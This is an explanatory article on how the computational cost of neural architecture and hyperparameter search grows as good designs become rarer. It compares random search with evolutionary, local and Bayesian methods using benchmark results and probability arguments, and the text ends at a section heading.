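# The cost of searching for rare, high-capability model designs

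## What it means for a model design to be rare and for a search to be cheap

Before training a neural network, someone has to choose its design, including how many layers it has, how they connect, and how large a correction the training procedure makes at each step. Some combinations work far better than others, but theory gives only partial guidance on which ones, so people mostly find out by training candidates and comparing their scores. Programs can automate this trial and error. This is called neural architecture search (NAS) when the program varies the network's structure, and hyperparameter optimization when it varies the training settings. How much computation a search takes depends partly on how rare good designs are, though researchers disagree about how much.

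### One search, carried out in full

Klein and Hutter (2019), in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, varied nine design choices in a two-layer network. Four concern its structure. They are the number of units in each layer (six options per layer, from 16 to 512) and each layer's activation function, the formula that turns a unit's input into its output (two options per layer). The other five concern training. They are the initial learning rate, whether that rate falls or stays fixed, the number of examples used for each update, and a dropout rate for each layer, which is the share of units switched off at random during training. Together, the options give 62,208 combinations. Klein and Hutter trained all of them, four times each, on four small prediction problems and recorded the error on data not used in training.

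The 62,208 combinations form a design space, the set of designs a search can choose from. Each design in it is a configuration, which may be an architecture, a set of hyperparameters, a training program, or all three. A hyperparameter is any setting fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. A trial is training and scoring one configuration once. The searcher chooses the bar, which is the score a configuration must reach to count as a find. On the problem that used protein data, errors varied by an order of magnitude or more, and only a small subset of configurations got below 0.3. The best averaged 0.2153. A find is therefore uncommon if the bar is an error of 0.3, and much rarer if it is 0.22.

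The four runs of a single configuration give slightly different results because each starts from a different random seed. Klein and Hutter found that this evaluation noise varied in size between configurations and shrank as training went on. The noise matters more when the search has to distinguish between designs that perform similarly. Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, retrained a top-ranked and a middling image classifier 100 times each, and the gap between the two was large compared with the spread of either one's results. One run of each is enough to tell those two apart, but may well not be enough to tell the best design from the tenth best.

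*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides a search into three parts: the space of designs, the strategy for exploring it, and the method of estimating performance. Klein and Hutter tried every configuration, which is feasible only in a tiny space of networks that need little compute. For larger spaces, the usual baseline is random search, which draws each configuration independently of earlier trials. Guided search uses earlier results to choose the next trial. For example, hill climbing repeatedly alters the best design so far, evolution copies and mutates the better members of a population, and Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to pick promising settings.

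The proposer is whatever suggests the next configuration to try. It can be a simple rule or a language model. LLMTuna, a tool released with *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), gives a language model the ordered history of configurations and scores, along with any training code or notes the user supplies, and prompts it for the next configuration.

### Rarity depends on the sampler

The hit rate, p, is the chance that one design drawn from a stated sampling distribution meets the capability threshold. A design is rare when p is low. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random sampling, which draws one design and returns it, from random search, which draws repeatedly and keeps the best design found so far. The hit rate is the chance that random sampling succeeds.

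Measuring p is straightforward where trials are cheap. Draw n configurations, train them, and record their errors e₁ to eₙ. The fraction with error below a threshold e is

F(e) = (number of configurations with eᵢ < e) / n

and p is the value of F at the bar. Radosavovic and colleagues did this for two spaces of image classifiers, each with 1,259,712 members and the same options for depth and width. The networks in one space had residual connections, shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, and the networks in the other did not. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, more than 80% of the residual networks had an error under 8%, against about 15% of the plain ones. The two spaces are the same size and the bar is the same, yet the hit rates differ more than fivefold.

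The size of a design space is a poor guide to how rare good designs are in it. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2020) started with about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible networks, each built in four stages, and then required the stages to share two settings that had varied freely. This reduced the number of possible networks by a factor of more than 5,000 but barely changed the distribution of errors, because it removed good and bad networks in roughly the same proportion.

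The chance of picking a top design at random depends on which list is sampled. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained every one of about 423,000 distinct image classifiers. The best network and the eleven that scored within two standard errors of it form a top group of twelve. The scheme for encoding these networks has about 510 million possible entries, many of them invalid or duplicates. Of these, 11,570 correspond to the top twelve, so Ying and colleagues put the chance of drawing one at about 1 in 50,000. Sampling from the list of distinct networks instead would give a chance of 12 in 423,000, or about 1 in 35,000.

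That discrepancy is small, but the one between a blind sampler and a knowledgeable person can be enormous. Suppose a sampler that assembles networks from parts reaches some performance threshold once in a million draws, while an engineer who knows the literature reaches it once in fifty proposals. The good designs are the same in both cases. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) provides a real example on a smaller scale. Dong and Yang trained all 15,625 members of another space, and the ResNet design, which people had invented by hand years earlier, scored 93.97% on CIFAR-10. Averaged across 500 runs each, random search reached 93.70% and an evolutionary method reached 93.92%. Someone who proposed the textbook design on the first trial would have beaten the average run of either method. The comparison is not quite fair, because Dong and Yang deliberately made the space large enough to include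 ResNet-like designs.

A guided search changes its sampling distribution as it goes, so its chance of a hit should rise from one trial to the next. Comparing searchers therefore requires a fixed measure of rarity. The sensible one is the hit rate of a random sampler over a stated list of designs, and we can then count how many trials each searcher needs at that hit rate. If we measured difficulty by each searcher's own hit rate, an expert's advantage would not show up, because the same search would be rated as easier for the expert.

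### Trials, cost per trial and the exponent

The cost of a search is a product:

total cost = number of trials × cost per trial

Dividing by the number of finds gives the cost per hit, the compute spent on average for each configuration that clears the bar. Random search needs 1/p trials per hit on average. For other searchers a convenient summary is

trials per hit ≈ C × (1/p)ᵃ

where C is a constant and a is the cost exponent. Random search has C = 1 and a = 1. A better constant saves the same factor at every level of rarity, while a lower exponent saves more the rarer the design.

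| Random draws per hit (1/p) | Random search | Constant ten times better (C = 0.1, a = 1) | Lower exponent (C = 1, a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The two improved searchers are indistinguishable in the top row, and much of the evidence has the same problem. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for whole learning algorithms built from elementary mathematical operations. On the simplest task, random search found one acceptable program in every 10⁷, and evolution was five times as efficient. That result is equally consistent with C = 0.2 and a = 1, or with C = 1 and a of about 0.9. The two pairs of values give different results only at other hit rates. At one in 10¹², evolution would still be five times as efficient under the first pair, but about sixteen times as efficient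 under the second. *AutoML-Zero* also found that evolution's lead widened as acceptable programs became scarcer, which suggests an exponent below 1, at least across the four types of task it compared.

The exponent summarizes a curve whose slope may change. Designs become rarer when the capability they must reach is raised in a fixed space, or when the space gains options that mostly make designs worse. A search that handles the first change well could still handle the second badly.

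A searcher can often reduce the compute per trial with a proxy, a test that stands in for full training, such as a smaller model or a shorter run. Ying and colleagues trained every network for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs (passes through the training data), so the shortest trial takes roughly a twenty-seventh of the compute of the longest. But the compute per trial and the number of trials are not independent. If a proxy ranks designs badly, the searcher either uses up the saving on more trials or confidently chooses the wrong design.

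The product also leaves out the cost of deciding what to try. Klein and Hutter treated this cost as negligible compared with training and ignored it. That is reasonable when a mutation rule makes the choices, but less so when a salaried expert or a large language model does. *TasteVal* (2026), which compared AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, put the cost of the best AI system at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost.

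### Rare, better and expensive are three different things

How rare a design is, how much better it is than common ones, and how many resources it takes to find are separate questions, but people often confuse them when arguing about search.

A design's rarity can be a poor guide to how much better it performs. In NAS-Bench-101, the top designs turn up about once in 50,000 random draws. The best of them classifies 94.32% of test images correctly, against 93.12% for a cell modelled on ResNet, so it makes about one-sixth fewer errors. Whether that is a large gain depends on the use, but it is smaller than the design's rarity might suggest, and most networks in the space score above 90%. Residual connections, by contrast, improve a network a great deal, yet good designs are the majority in a space that includes them.

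A local search can find a design in fairly few trials even when random sampling would very rarely find it. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that after 2,000 random trials on the NAS-Bench-101 space, the chosen network was still, on average, about half a percentage point below the best attainable accuracy. That many draws have only about a one-in-twenty chance of including any of the top twelve designs. But Ying and colleagues also found that similar networks have similar accuracy, and that 35.4% of the space lies within six small edits of a top design. A search that moves by small edits therefore has a good chance of starting close enough to a top design to reach it through successive improvements.

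### Three positions and four points of dispute

One view is that if only one candidate in a million can match a design, finding such a candidate takes about a million trials. On this view, clever search methods reduce the number of trials by some factor but don't change how it grows as designs get rarer. Many researchers in the field hold instead that good designs resemble one another, so a search that learns from its own trials can avoid most of them. The most recent view is that capable AI systems do change how the number of trials grows, because they use knowledge of earlier research to choose each trial and choose better as they improve.

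These positions differ first on whether a design space has structure that a search can use. If scores near a good design were like scores anywhere else, earlier trials would not help, and no search would do better than random sampling. The small benchmark spaces do have such structure. Klein and Hutter listed ten single-setting changes to their best configuration on the protein data, and nine of the ten altered versions still got below 0.3, a level that few configurations in the whole space reach. In NAS-Bench-101, the similarity between networks' scores is indistinguishable from noise beyond about six edits. Nobody can check a space of 10¹⁸ designs in the same exhaustive way.

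Radosavovic and colleagues, in the 2020 work, went on narrowing their space until about 3 × 10⁸ designs remained, and they found that about 32 random draws were then likely to yield a good one. People did the narrowing by training hundreds of sampled networks at each step and studying what the good ones had in common, and that effort should be counted as part of the search. Elsken and colleagues point out that prior knowledge simplifies the search but may exclude building blocks that nobody has thought of yet. Computation can also do some of the narrowing. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) describes choosing a small set of configurations from a pool of 4,000 by their results on 4,000 synthetic tasks, before any use of the benchmark itself.

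Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, estimated that the more efficient ways of scoring an architecture use ten to a thousand times less compute than full training, but are less accurate. That reduction would be much larger than most differences between search strategies. But Klein and Hutter found that the rankings from short and long training runs matched less closely among the top configurations, which are the ones a search for rare designs has to tell apart.

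The last dispute is whether capable models improve the constant or the exponent. The usual measure of a model's advantage is the compute multiplier, which is how many times as much experimental compute another searcher would need to reach the same score. *TasteVal* gives its best model, Claude Opus 5.5, a multiplier of 2.30 over human experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and finds that multipliers have doubled every three months since December 2025. This growth is compatible with an exponent of exactly 1, because the constant C can halve every few months while a design that is ten times rarer still takes ten times as much compute to find. It is also uncertain how much a model's knowledge contributes without a good search procedure. In *A Language-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Efficient LoRA Hyperparameter Search* (2026), a method that combines a language model with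 Bayesian optimization to tune the training of other language models beat one that replaced every component of the optimizer with prompts to a model. Showing that the exponent has improved would require measuring the multiplier at several hit rates and finding that it is larger where hits are rarer.

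## The case that rarity means cost

The view that a rarer design costs proportionally more to find starts from a short calculation about random search. Suppose each draw clears the bar with probability p. The searcher always spends one trial, and with probability 1 − p is then back at the start. The average wait T therefore satisfies

T = 1 + (1 − p)T

which gives T = 1/p. The average makes a poor budget, though, because waits vary so much. All of n independent draws miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a searcher who pays for exactly 1/p trials still comes away with nothing about 37% of the time when p is small. To bring the chance of failure down to 5%, the number of trials has to reach

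n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Random search needs 59 trials for a 95% chance of finding a design in the top 5%, whether the space has three hyperparameters or thirty. For a one-in-a-million design, it needs about 3 million. If each trial takes an hour on one processor, 3 million trials take about 340 processor-years. Running the trials in parallel on a large cluster shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute.

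Earlier failures don't help either. After a million misses, the expected wait for a one-in-a-million design is another million trials. In a finite space the searcher can avoid trying the same design twice, but this saves little. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the average length of a search without repeats as (N + 1)/(g + 1) trials, where N is the number of designs and g the number that are good enough. For the twelve top networks among the 423,000 in NAS-Bench-101, that is about 32,500 trials instead of 35,000. The most this can save is half the trials, when only one design is good enough.

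### How much better the rare designs are

Whether these numbers matter depends on how much a searcher gains by holding out for a rarer design. Suppose first that scores follow a normal distribution. A random search then needs about 44 trials on average to beat the mean by two standard deviations, 741 to beat it by three, 31,600 for four and 3.5 million for five. Each additional standard deviation multiplies the number of trials needed, first by 17, then by 43 and then by 110. Similarly, the best of 10 trials is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. This is the most discouraging version of the case, because steady improvement requires the number of trials to grow faster than exponentially.

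But a bell curve has no upper limit, and real scores usually do. No classifier gets more than 100% of its answers right, and any finite list of designs has a best member. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, worked out what the top of the distribution should look like when such a limit exists. Their argument concerns the loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce. Near the best settings, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from them, as height does near the bottom of a smooth bowl. Settings whose loss is within a gap g of the minimum therefore lie within a distance proportional to √g in every direction that matters. If γ directions matter, the share of the space that these settings fill is proportional to (√g) multiplied by itself γ times, so

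p ≈ (g / G)^(γ/2)

where G is the gap at which the formula reaches 1. Lourie and colleagues call γ the effective number of hyperparameters. When γ is 2, halving the remaining gap doubles the number of trials, and when γ is 1 it multiplies them by only 1.4. When γ is 20, it multiplies them by about a thousand.

| Random draws per hit (1/p) | Normal scores: standard deviations above the mean | Bounded scores, γ = 2: share of the gap G still left | Bounded scores, γ = 20: share of the gap G still left |
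|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 0.01% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.0001% | 25% |

In the γ = 2 column, a one-in-a-hundred design is already nearly as capable as the best design in the space. Finding a one-in-a-million design takes ten thousand times as much searching for hardly any more capability.

Ordinary tuning looks like that column. Lourie and colleagues drew 1,024 random configurations in each of three settings: training a small language model, adapting an existing language model to a classification task, and training an image classifier. With normally distributed noise added to account for random seeds, the formula closely matched the best 34% to 57% of the configurations. They estimated γ to be 1 for two language classifiers with five hyperparameters, and 2 for three image networks with seven. Noise further limits the value of a rare setting. When they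 retrained good configurations of the image classifier many times, the error rate varied with a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points, so a configuration that improves on others by less than this is hard to recognize.

Good settings also seem to become more common as models grow. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) sampled training settings for language models of several sizes and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best attainable loss. The share was 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters and 28.1% for models with 134 million, so the average number of trials needed to find one falls from about 13 to fewer than 4. Meeting a stricter standard still takes more trials. They needed the best of 256 configurations at each size to fit an accurate law relating model size to loss, and they could not see a reliable law with 4 or 16.

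These results weaken the claim that rarity makes search harder in any way that matters, at least for tuning. They don't refute it for new architectures or learning rules, because all of the experiments varied the settings of designs already known to work. A space of unfamiliar architectures may have many more choices that matter, which would move it toward the γ = 20 column, and it may have no smooth bowl at all. Some kinds of score could also have a heavy tail. If the chance of exceeding a score x falls as 1/x², for example, doubling the target score always takes four times as many trials, and a design a million times rarer scores a thousand times as high. That can't happen with accuracy, but it is conceivable for a measure such as the training compute a design saves.

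### What another trial buys

A searcher who has already run some random trials can estimate the value of a given budget without knowing the shape of the distribution. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected validation performance, which is the average best score after n trials on data that the model did not train on. The best of n scores is at or below v only if all n are, and this has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

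E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

where the sum runs over the scores observed and P(V ≤ v) is the fraction of trials that scored v or less. Suppose four trials scored 60, 70, 80 and 90. With n = 2 the formula gives them weights of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best of two is 81.25, against an average of 75 for a single trial.

The estimate is slightly low because the formula can count the same trial twice. Averaging over the six pairs of different trials gives 83.3. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared the two approaches in simulations and still preferred the original formula, which had a smaller average squared error because the unbiased alternative varied more from sample to sample. Both apply only to budgets no larger than the number of trials already run, so neither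 can estimate what a much longer search would find.

Curves of this kind can change which design looks better. In the 2019 work, Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a convolutional neural network on the task of judging a sentence's sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for up to about ten trials, and the neural network was ahead after that. The neural network was more capable, but its good settings were rarer, so only people who could run more than about ten trials could expect to benefit from it.

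Navon and Bronstein (2022), in *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning*, asked what the next trial is worth after k trials. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected gain is

∫₀¹ F(w)ᵏ (1 − F(w)) dw

where F(w) is the chance that one trial scores w or less. At each level w, the expression multiplies the chance that every earlier trial fell short by the chance that the next one doesn't. Improvements also become less frequent. If there are no ties, each of the first k + 1 trials is equally likely to be the best, so the hundredth trial has a 1% chance of setting a record. Estimating the gain from the trials themselves is harder. Navon and Bronstein prove that the error is at most 6√(ln k / k) with high probability, but after 1,000 trials this bound is still about 0.5 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.

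Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) report a much larger set of measurements in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained 162,864 policies, programs that choose actions for a simulated robot or a game player, on recordings of earlier behaviour, running about 200 trials for most pairs of algorithm and dataset. On tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials. On Atari games, where the program chooses among a few buttons, the best score kept rising until the end. Among the top quarter of configurations, scores differed about as much between configurations as between random seeds, as one would expect near an upper limit.

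The early plateau is good evidence that decent settings are common in the continuous tasks, but weaker evidence about rare ones. Omi and colleagues judged progress against the best of their own 200 trials, and 200 random draws have only about a 2% chance of including a one-in-ten-thousand design. Their search also combined random draws with a form of Bayesian optimization, so the curve probably rises somewhat faster than it would with random search alone.

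### The no-free-lunch theorem

This arithmetic assumes random search. Rare designs are expensive for everyone only if cleverer methods can't do better. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that they can't under one condition.

Take a finite set of designs and a finite set of possible scores. A function f assigns a score to every design, and the theorem considers all such functions. An algorithm picks designs one at a time, never repeats one, and knows nothing except the scores it has received so far. Let Y(f, m, a) be the list of scores that algorithm a receives in m trials on f, and let c be any rule for grading such a list, for example by its best score. Then for any two algorithms a and b, any m and any grade k,

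Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

where both sums run over all functions f, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. In words, the number of functions on which a earns the grade k is the same as the number on which b does. Any advantage that an algorithm has on some functions is exactly offset by its disadvantage on others.

In the set of all functions, every combination of scores for the untried designs occurs equally often, whatever the tried designs scored, so past results carry no information about the next trial. Wolpert and Macready point out that, averaged over all these functions, a method that always moves toward better scores is no better at finding the highest score than one that always moves toward worse ones.

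In the extreme case, only one of N designs is good enough and all the others score the same, so each failed trial rules out one design and gives no hint about where to look next. Averaged over all the possible locations of the good design, every algorithm that never tries the same design twice needs (N + 1)/2 trials, and no algorithm can do better. If the space of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ networks that Radosavovic and colleagues started with had been like this, finding the one good network would have taken about 9 × 10¹⁷ trials on average.

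The standard reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible functions, and Wolpert and Macready agree that no practitioner faces such a draw. Later work showed that the theorem holds for a smaller class of equally likely functions exactly when the class is closed under permutation, meaning that if it contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling that function's scores among the designs. The set of all needle functions is closed, but few classes are. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives a formula which implies that for yes-or-no functions of three binary choices, only 511 of about 10⁷⁷ classes are closed.

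That count proves less than it seems to, because the classes of problems found in nature aren't chosen at random, and neither are the functions. Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, based on steepness. If a small change to a design can never take the score from the worst value to the best, the class of possible functions is not closed under permutation, and the theorem fails. Adding a twenty-first layer to a twenty-layer network, for example, seems very unlikely to change the score that much in general. For settings that vary continuously, such as the learning rate, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that no such theorem holds except in a few extreme cases.

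So the theorem doesn't show that guided search must take the full 1/p tries in practice. But showing that its conditions fail also proves less than people sometimes assume. It means that some algorithm beats some other algorithm on average, but the advantage may be tiny. Wolpert and Macready add that the existence of structure alone is no reason to prefer one method over another, since averaging over all kinds of structure makes the methods equal again. The searcher has to know something about the structure and choose a method that uses it. Whether design spaces have enough usable structure to lower the exponent is an empirical question.

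### What evolution spent

People who forecast AI progress have also looked to natural evolution, the only search known to have produced human-level intelligence. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors used facts about brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it might take to train an AI system that could transform the world. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the report's evolution anchor assumes training would take as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds by about 10²⁵ operations per second across all the animals alive at a time, and got 10⁴¹ operations.

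Sempere (2022) notes in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that Cotra treated this estimate as close to an upper limit and gave it only 10% of the weight in the final forecast. Sempere accepts that rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans, but thinks the estimate may be too low because it counts what the neurons computed and leaves out the environment, which a rerun would also have to simulate. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports an estimate by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that matching the computation behind the evolution of intelligence would take more than another century of Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip.

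These figures show that a search can succeed even when its cost is enormous. They are weak evidence of how cost grows with rarity, because nobody knows how rare brains like ours are among possible nervous systems, and a single success can't show a trend. Evolution is also a guided search, so its cost is not an estimate of 1/p, the average number of tries a random search would need.

Shulman and Bostrom raised a more basic problem. Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was. Suppose that only one suitable planet in a million ever produces intelligent life. Its inhabitants, looking only at their own planet's history, might estimate that evolving intelligence takes 10⁴¹ operations. But the computation per success has to include the failures, and if the other planets used similar amounts, it would be 10⁴⁷ operations. The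 evolution anchor may therefore be far too low.

Other animals provide a partial check on this, because our existence guarantees that one lineage reached human intelligence but not that octopuses, crows or elephants would become clever. In a set of slides, Shulman observes that these animals' abilities seem to have evolved fairly easily from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. Human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve from there, or the last step, from the level of a crow or a chimpanzee to that of a human, may be the improbable one. It is also possible that the ancestor was improbable, with a nervous system that happened to be unusually easy to extend, in which case its clever descendants together count as only one independent piece of evidence.

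## The case that guided search finds rare designs cheaply

Random search needs about 1/p trials on average because it makes no use of the draws that miss. But a trial usually returns a score, and a design that falls short of the target may still be better than most. If small changes to a fairly good design sometimes produce a better one, a searcher can reach a very rare design through a series of improvements, none of which is rare. The total number of trials is the sum of those needed for each improvement, which can be far smaller than 1/p because the odds against getting every improvement in a single draw multiply.

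### A target of 20 bits

Suppose the target is one particular string of 20 zeros and ones. A random string matches it with probability 1/2²⁰, so random search needs 1,048,576 draws on average. Now suppose the search can also use the number of correct bits in each string it tries. The simplest evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1) EA, starts from a random string. At each step, it copies the current string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/20, and replaces the current string with the copy if the copy has at least as many correct bits.

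When i of n bits are wrong, one way to improve is to flip exactly one of the wrong bits and leave everything else alone. This happens with probability

i × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ i / (en)

where e is about 2.718, so the average wait for an improvement is at most en/i trials. In the worst case the search starts with every bit wrong and has to fix them one at a time. Adding up the waits gives

expected trials ≤ en × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) = e·n·Hₙ

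where Hₙ stands for the sum in brackets. For 20 bits, Hₙ is about 3.6 and the bound is about 196 trials. The true average is lower, because a random start already has about half the bits right. A more precise formula from Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, puts it at about 130. A larger population would not help much. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) proves that every algorithm relying on mutation alone, at this mutation rate, needs nearly as many trials as the bound when strings are long.

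*Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (2020) extends the reasoning to lower performance targets. On average, this algorithm needs at most en(Hₙ − Hₙ₋ₖ) trials to get k bits right.

| Correct bits required | Random draws per hit | Evolutionary algorithm, upper bound on average trials |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 48 | 71 |
| 18 of 20 | 4,970 | 114 |
| 19 of 20 | 49,932 | 141 |
| 20 of 20 | 1,048,576 | 196 |

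The bound is above the random figure in the first row because it assumes that every bit starts out wrong. Requiring 20 correct bits instead of 18 makes hits 211 times rarer but adds only about 82 trials.

Making the string longer has a similar effect. With 40 bits, random search needs about 1.1 trillion draws, while the evolutionary algorithm needs at most 465. The bound's cost exponent between 20 and 40 bits is therefore only about 0.06. The exponent keeps falling for longer strings because the number of trials grows only slightly faster than the number of bits, which is the logarithm of 1/p.

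### A one-in-a-million event in six stages

Engineers use the same idea to estimate how often a well-designed building would fail in an earthquake. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced their version, subset simulation, in 2001, although *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to a much older technique called multilevel splitting. As Zuev (2015) explains in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, engineers draw 1,000 random cases, keep the 100 that come closest to failure, and set a threshold just below them. They make small random changes to these cases, rejecting any change that drops a case below the threshold, until they have 1,000 cases above it. Then they keep the top 100 of those and set a higher threshold.

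Each stage keeps one case in ten, so six stages reach a one-in-a-million event. That takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 draws, whereas plain random sampling needs a million on average to see the event once. Zuev ran the method on an event with a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and estimated the probability at 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰ using 9,100 draws.

Most of those draws are there to measure the probability accurately. Someone who wants only a single design could manage with far fewer. Let r₁ be the chance that a random draw reaches the first stage, and let each later rₖ be the chance that a small change to a design at stage k − 1 reaches stage k. Then

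average trials = 1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r₆

If r, the chance that a small change reaches the next stage, is one in ten at every stage, the six stages take 60 trials in total. If a small change is no more likely than a fresh draw to reach the next stage, the last stage alone takes a million trials, and searching in stages has no advantage. Real searches could fall anywhere between these extremes. For example, if the number of trials per stage grows as the square root of rarity, the six stages take about 3, 10, 32, 100, 316 and 1,000 trials, or about 1,460 in total, and the cost exponent is 0.5. So the exponent can be well below 1 even if each improvement is harder to find than the last, provided that improvements become scarce more slowly than random hits do.

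*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) derives how much computation adaptive multilevel splitting needs to estimate the probability p of a rare event, assuming the searcher can draw freely from everything above the current threshold. For a given accuracy, the computation is roughly proportional to (ln p)² − ln p, compared with (1 − p)/p for plain sampling. Moving from a one-in-a-million event to a one-in-a-trillion event multiplies the computation by about four for splitting and by a million for plain sampling.

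Bréhier and colleagues call the assumption that fresh cases can be drawn freely from above a threshold "a severe limitation". Usually they can't be, so the method has to alter the cases it already has, and the results resemble the originals. Zuev notes that very small changes produce near-copies, while very large ones mostly produce cases below the threshold, so the method repeats the old cases instead. A search for model designs has the same problem. A hundred variants of one good network may all lead to the same dead end, and would then help the search little more than a single variant.

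### How guided methods choose the next trial

Hill climbing is the most direct way to use small improvements. *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (White, Nolen and Savani, 2020) describes a basic version. The program trains a random architecture and all of its neighbours, which differ from it by one operation or one connection. It then moves to the best neighbour and repeats until no neighbour is better. In NAS-Bench-201, each architecture has six connections with five possible operations on each, so it has 24 neighbours. Another version reduces the amount of training by moving as soon as it finds any improvement. Both versions may end at a local optimum, a design that is better than its neighbours but not the best in the space. The usual remedy is to start again from another random design.

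Hill climbing works especially well when the parts of a good design contribute separately. In *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search*, Den Ottelander and colleagues (2020) looked for networks that were accurate but needed little computation. Each network had 14 positions, each either empty or holding one of two processing blocks. About one random network in 12,000 has at least 12 empty positions. Their local search went through the positions in random order and tried all three options at each, so a full pass took 29 trials. It found the sparse, efficient networks quickly, while random search struggled to find them. This is an easy case, since removing any block reduces computation regardless of what the other positions contain. On NAS-Bench-101, the differences between the methods were negligible.

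Evolutionary methods maintain a population of designs. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) began with 100 random architectures. In each cycle, their program drew 25 members at random and chose the most accurate as the parent. It then made a copy with one random mutation, usually a rewired connection or a replaced operation. The program trained this child and added it to the population in place of the oldest member. The experiments continued until the program had trained 20,000 models, and evolution found more accurate networks than random search in all five runs of each method.

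Removing the oldest member instead of a poor one protects the search against lucky scores. The best of the 100 members still has time to reproduce. It has about a 22% chance of being in each sample of 25, so it will have about 22 children before it is removed if nothing better comes along. If only poor members were removed, a mediocre architecture with one lucky training run could stay for the whole search and keep producing children. When every member is eventually removed, an architecture can last only if its copies also score well when trained afresh. Real and colleagues tested this explanation on an artificial problem where noise was the only difficulty, and removing the oldest member worked better there.

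CMA-ES, a related method for numerical settings, draws each batch of trials from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the best members of the batch.

Bayesian optimization puts more effort into choosing each trial. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, recommends it for problems with fewer than about 20 dimensions, where each trial is so expensive that the searcher can afford only a few hundred. After some initial trials, often random ones, the program fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried configuration and how uncertain that prediction is. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby configurations have similar scores. Its predictions are therefore precise near past trials and vague far from them. An acquisition rule then turns the predictions into a choice. The most common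 rule picks the configuration x with the highest expected improvement,

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − best score so far, 0)]

where f(x) is the unknown score. Suppose the best accuracy so far is 90%. The surrogate predicts 90% for configuration A, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 88% for configuration B, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The expected improvement is 0.2 points for A and 0.8 for B, so the program tries B, even though B will probably score lower. It then adds the result to its data, refits the surrogate and chooses again.

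*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) reports on a competition in which 65 teams tuned standard machine learning models with 128 trials per problem. All but four teams beat random search. Of the ready-made packages that Turner and colleagues tested, the two best concentrated their trials near good settings they had already found. The packages based on evolution, including one for CMA-ES, did worse than those based on Bayesian optimization, as expected, since evolutionary methods generally need thousands of trials to be competitive.

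The competition is good evidence that guided search helps with ordinary tuning, but it shows little about rare designs, because random search already has a 95% chance of finding a one-in-43 configuration in 128 trials. Guided search may also offer only a constant-factor speedup. In a comparison reported in *Hyperband*, a paper on allocating compute among trials, random search beat two Bayesian methods when it ran for twice as long.

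### Few hyperparameters matter for any one task

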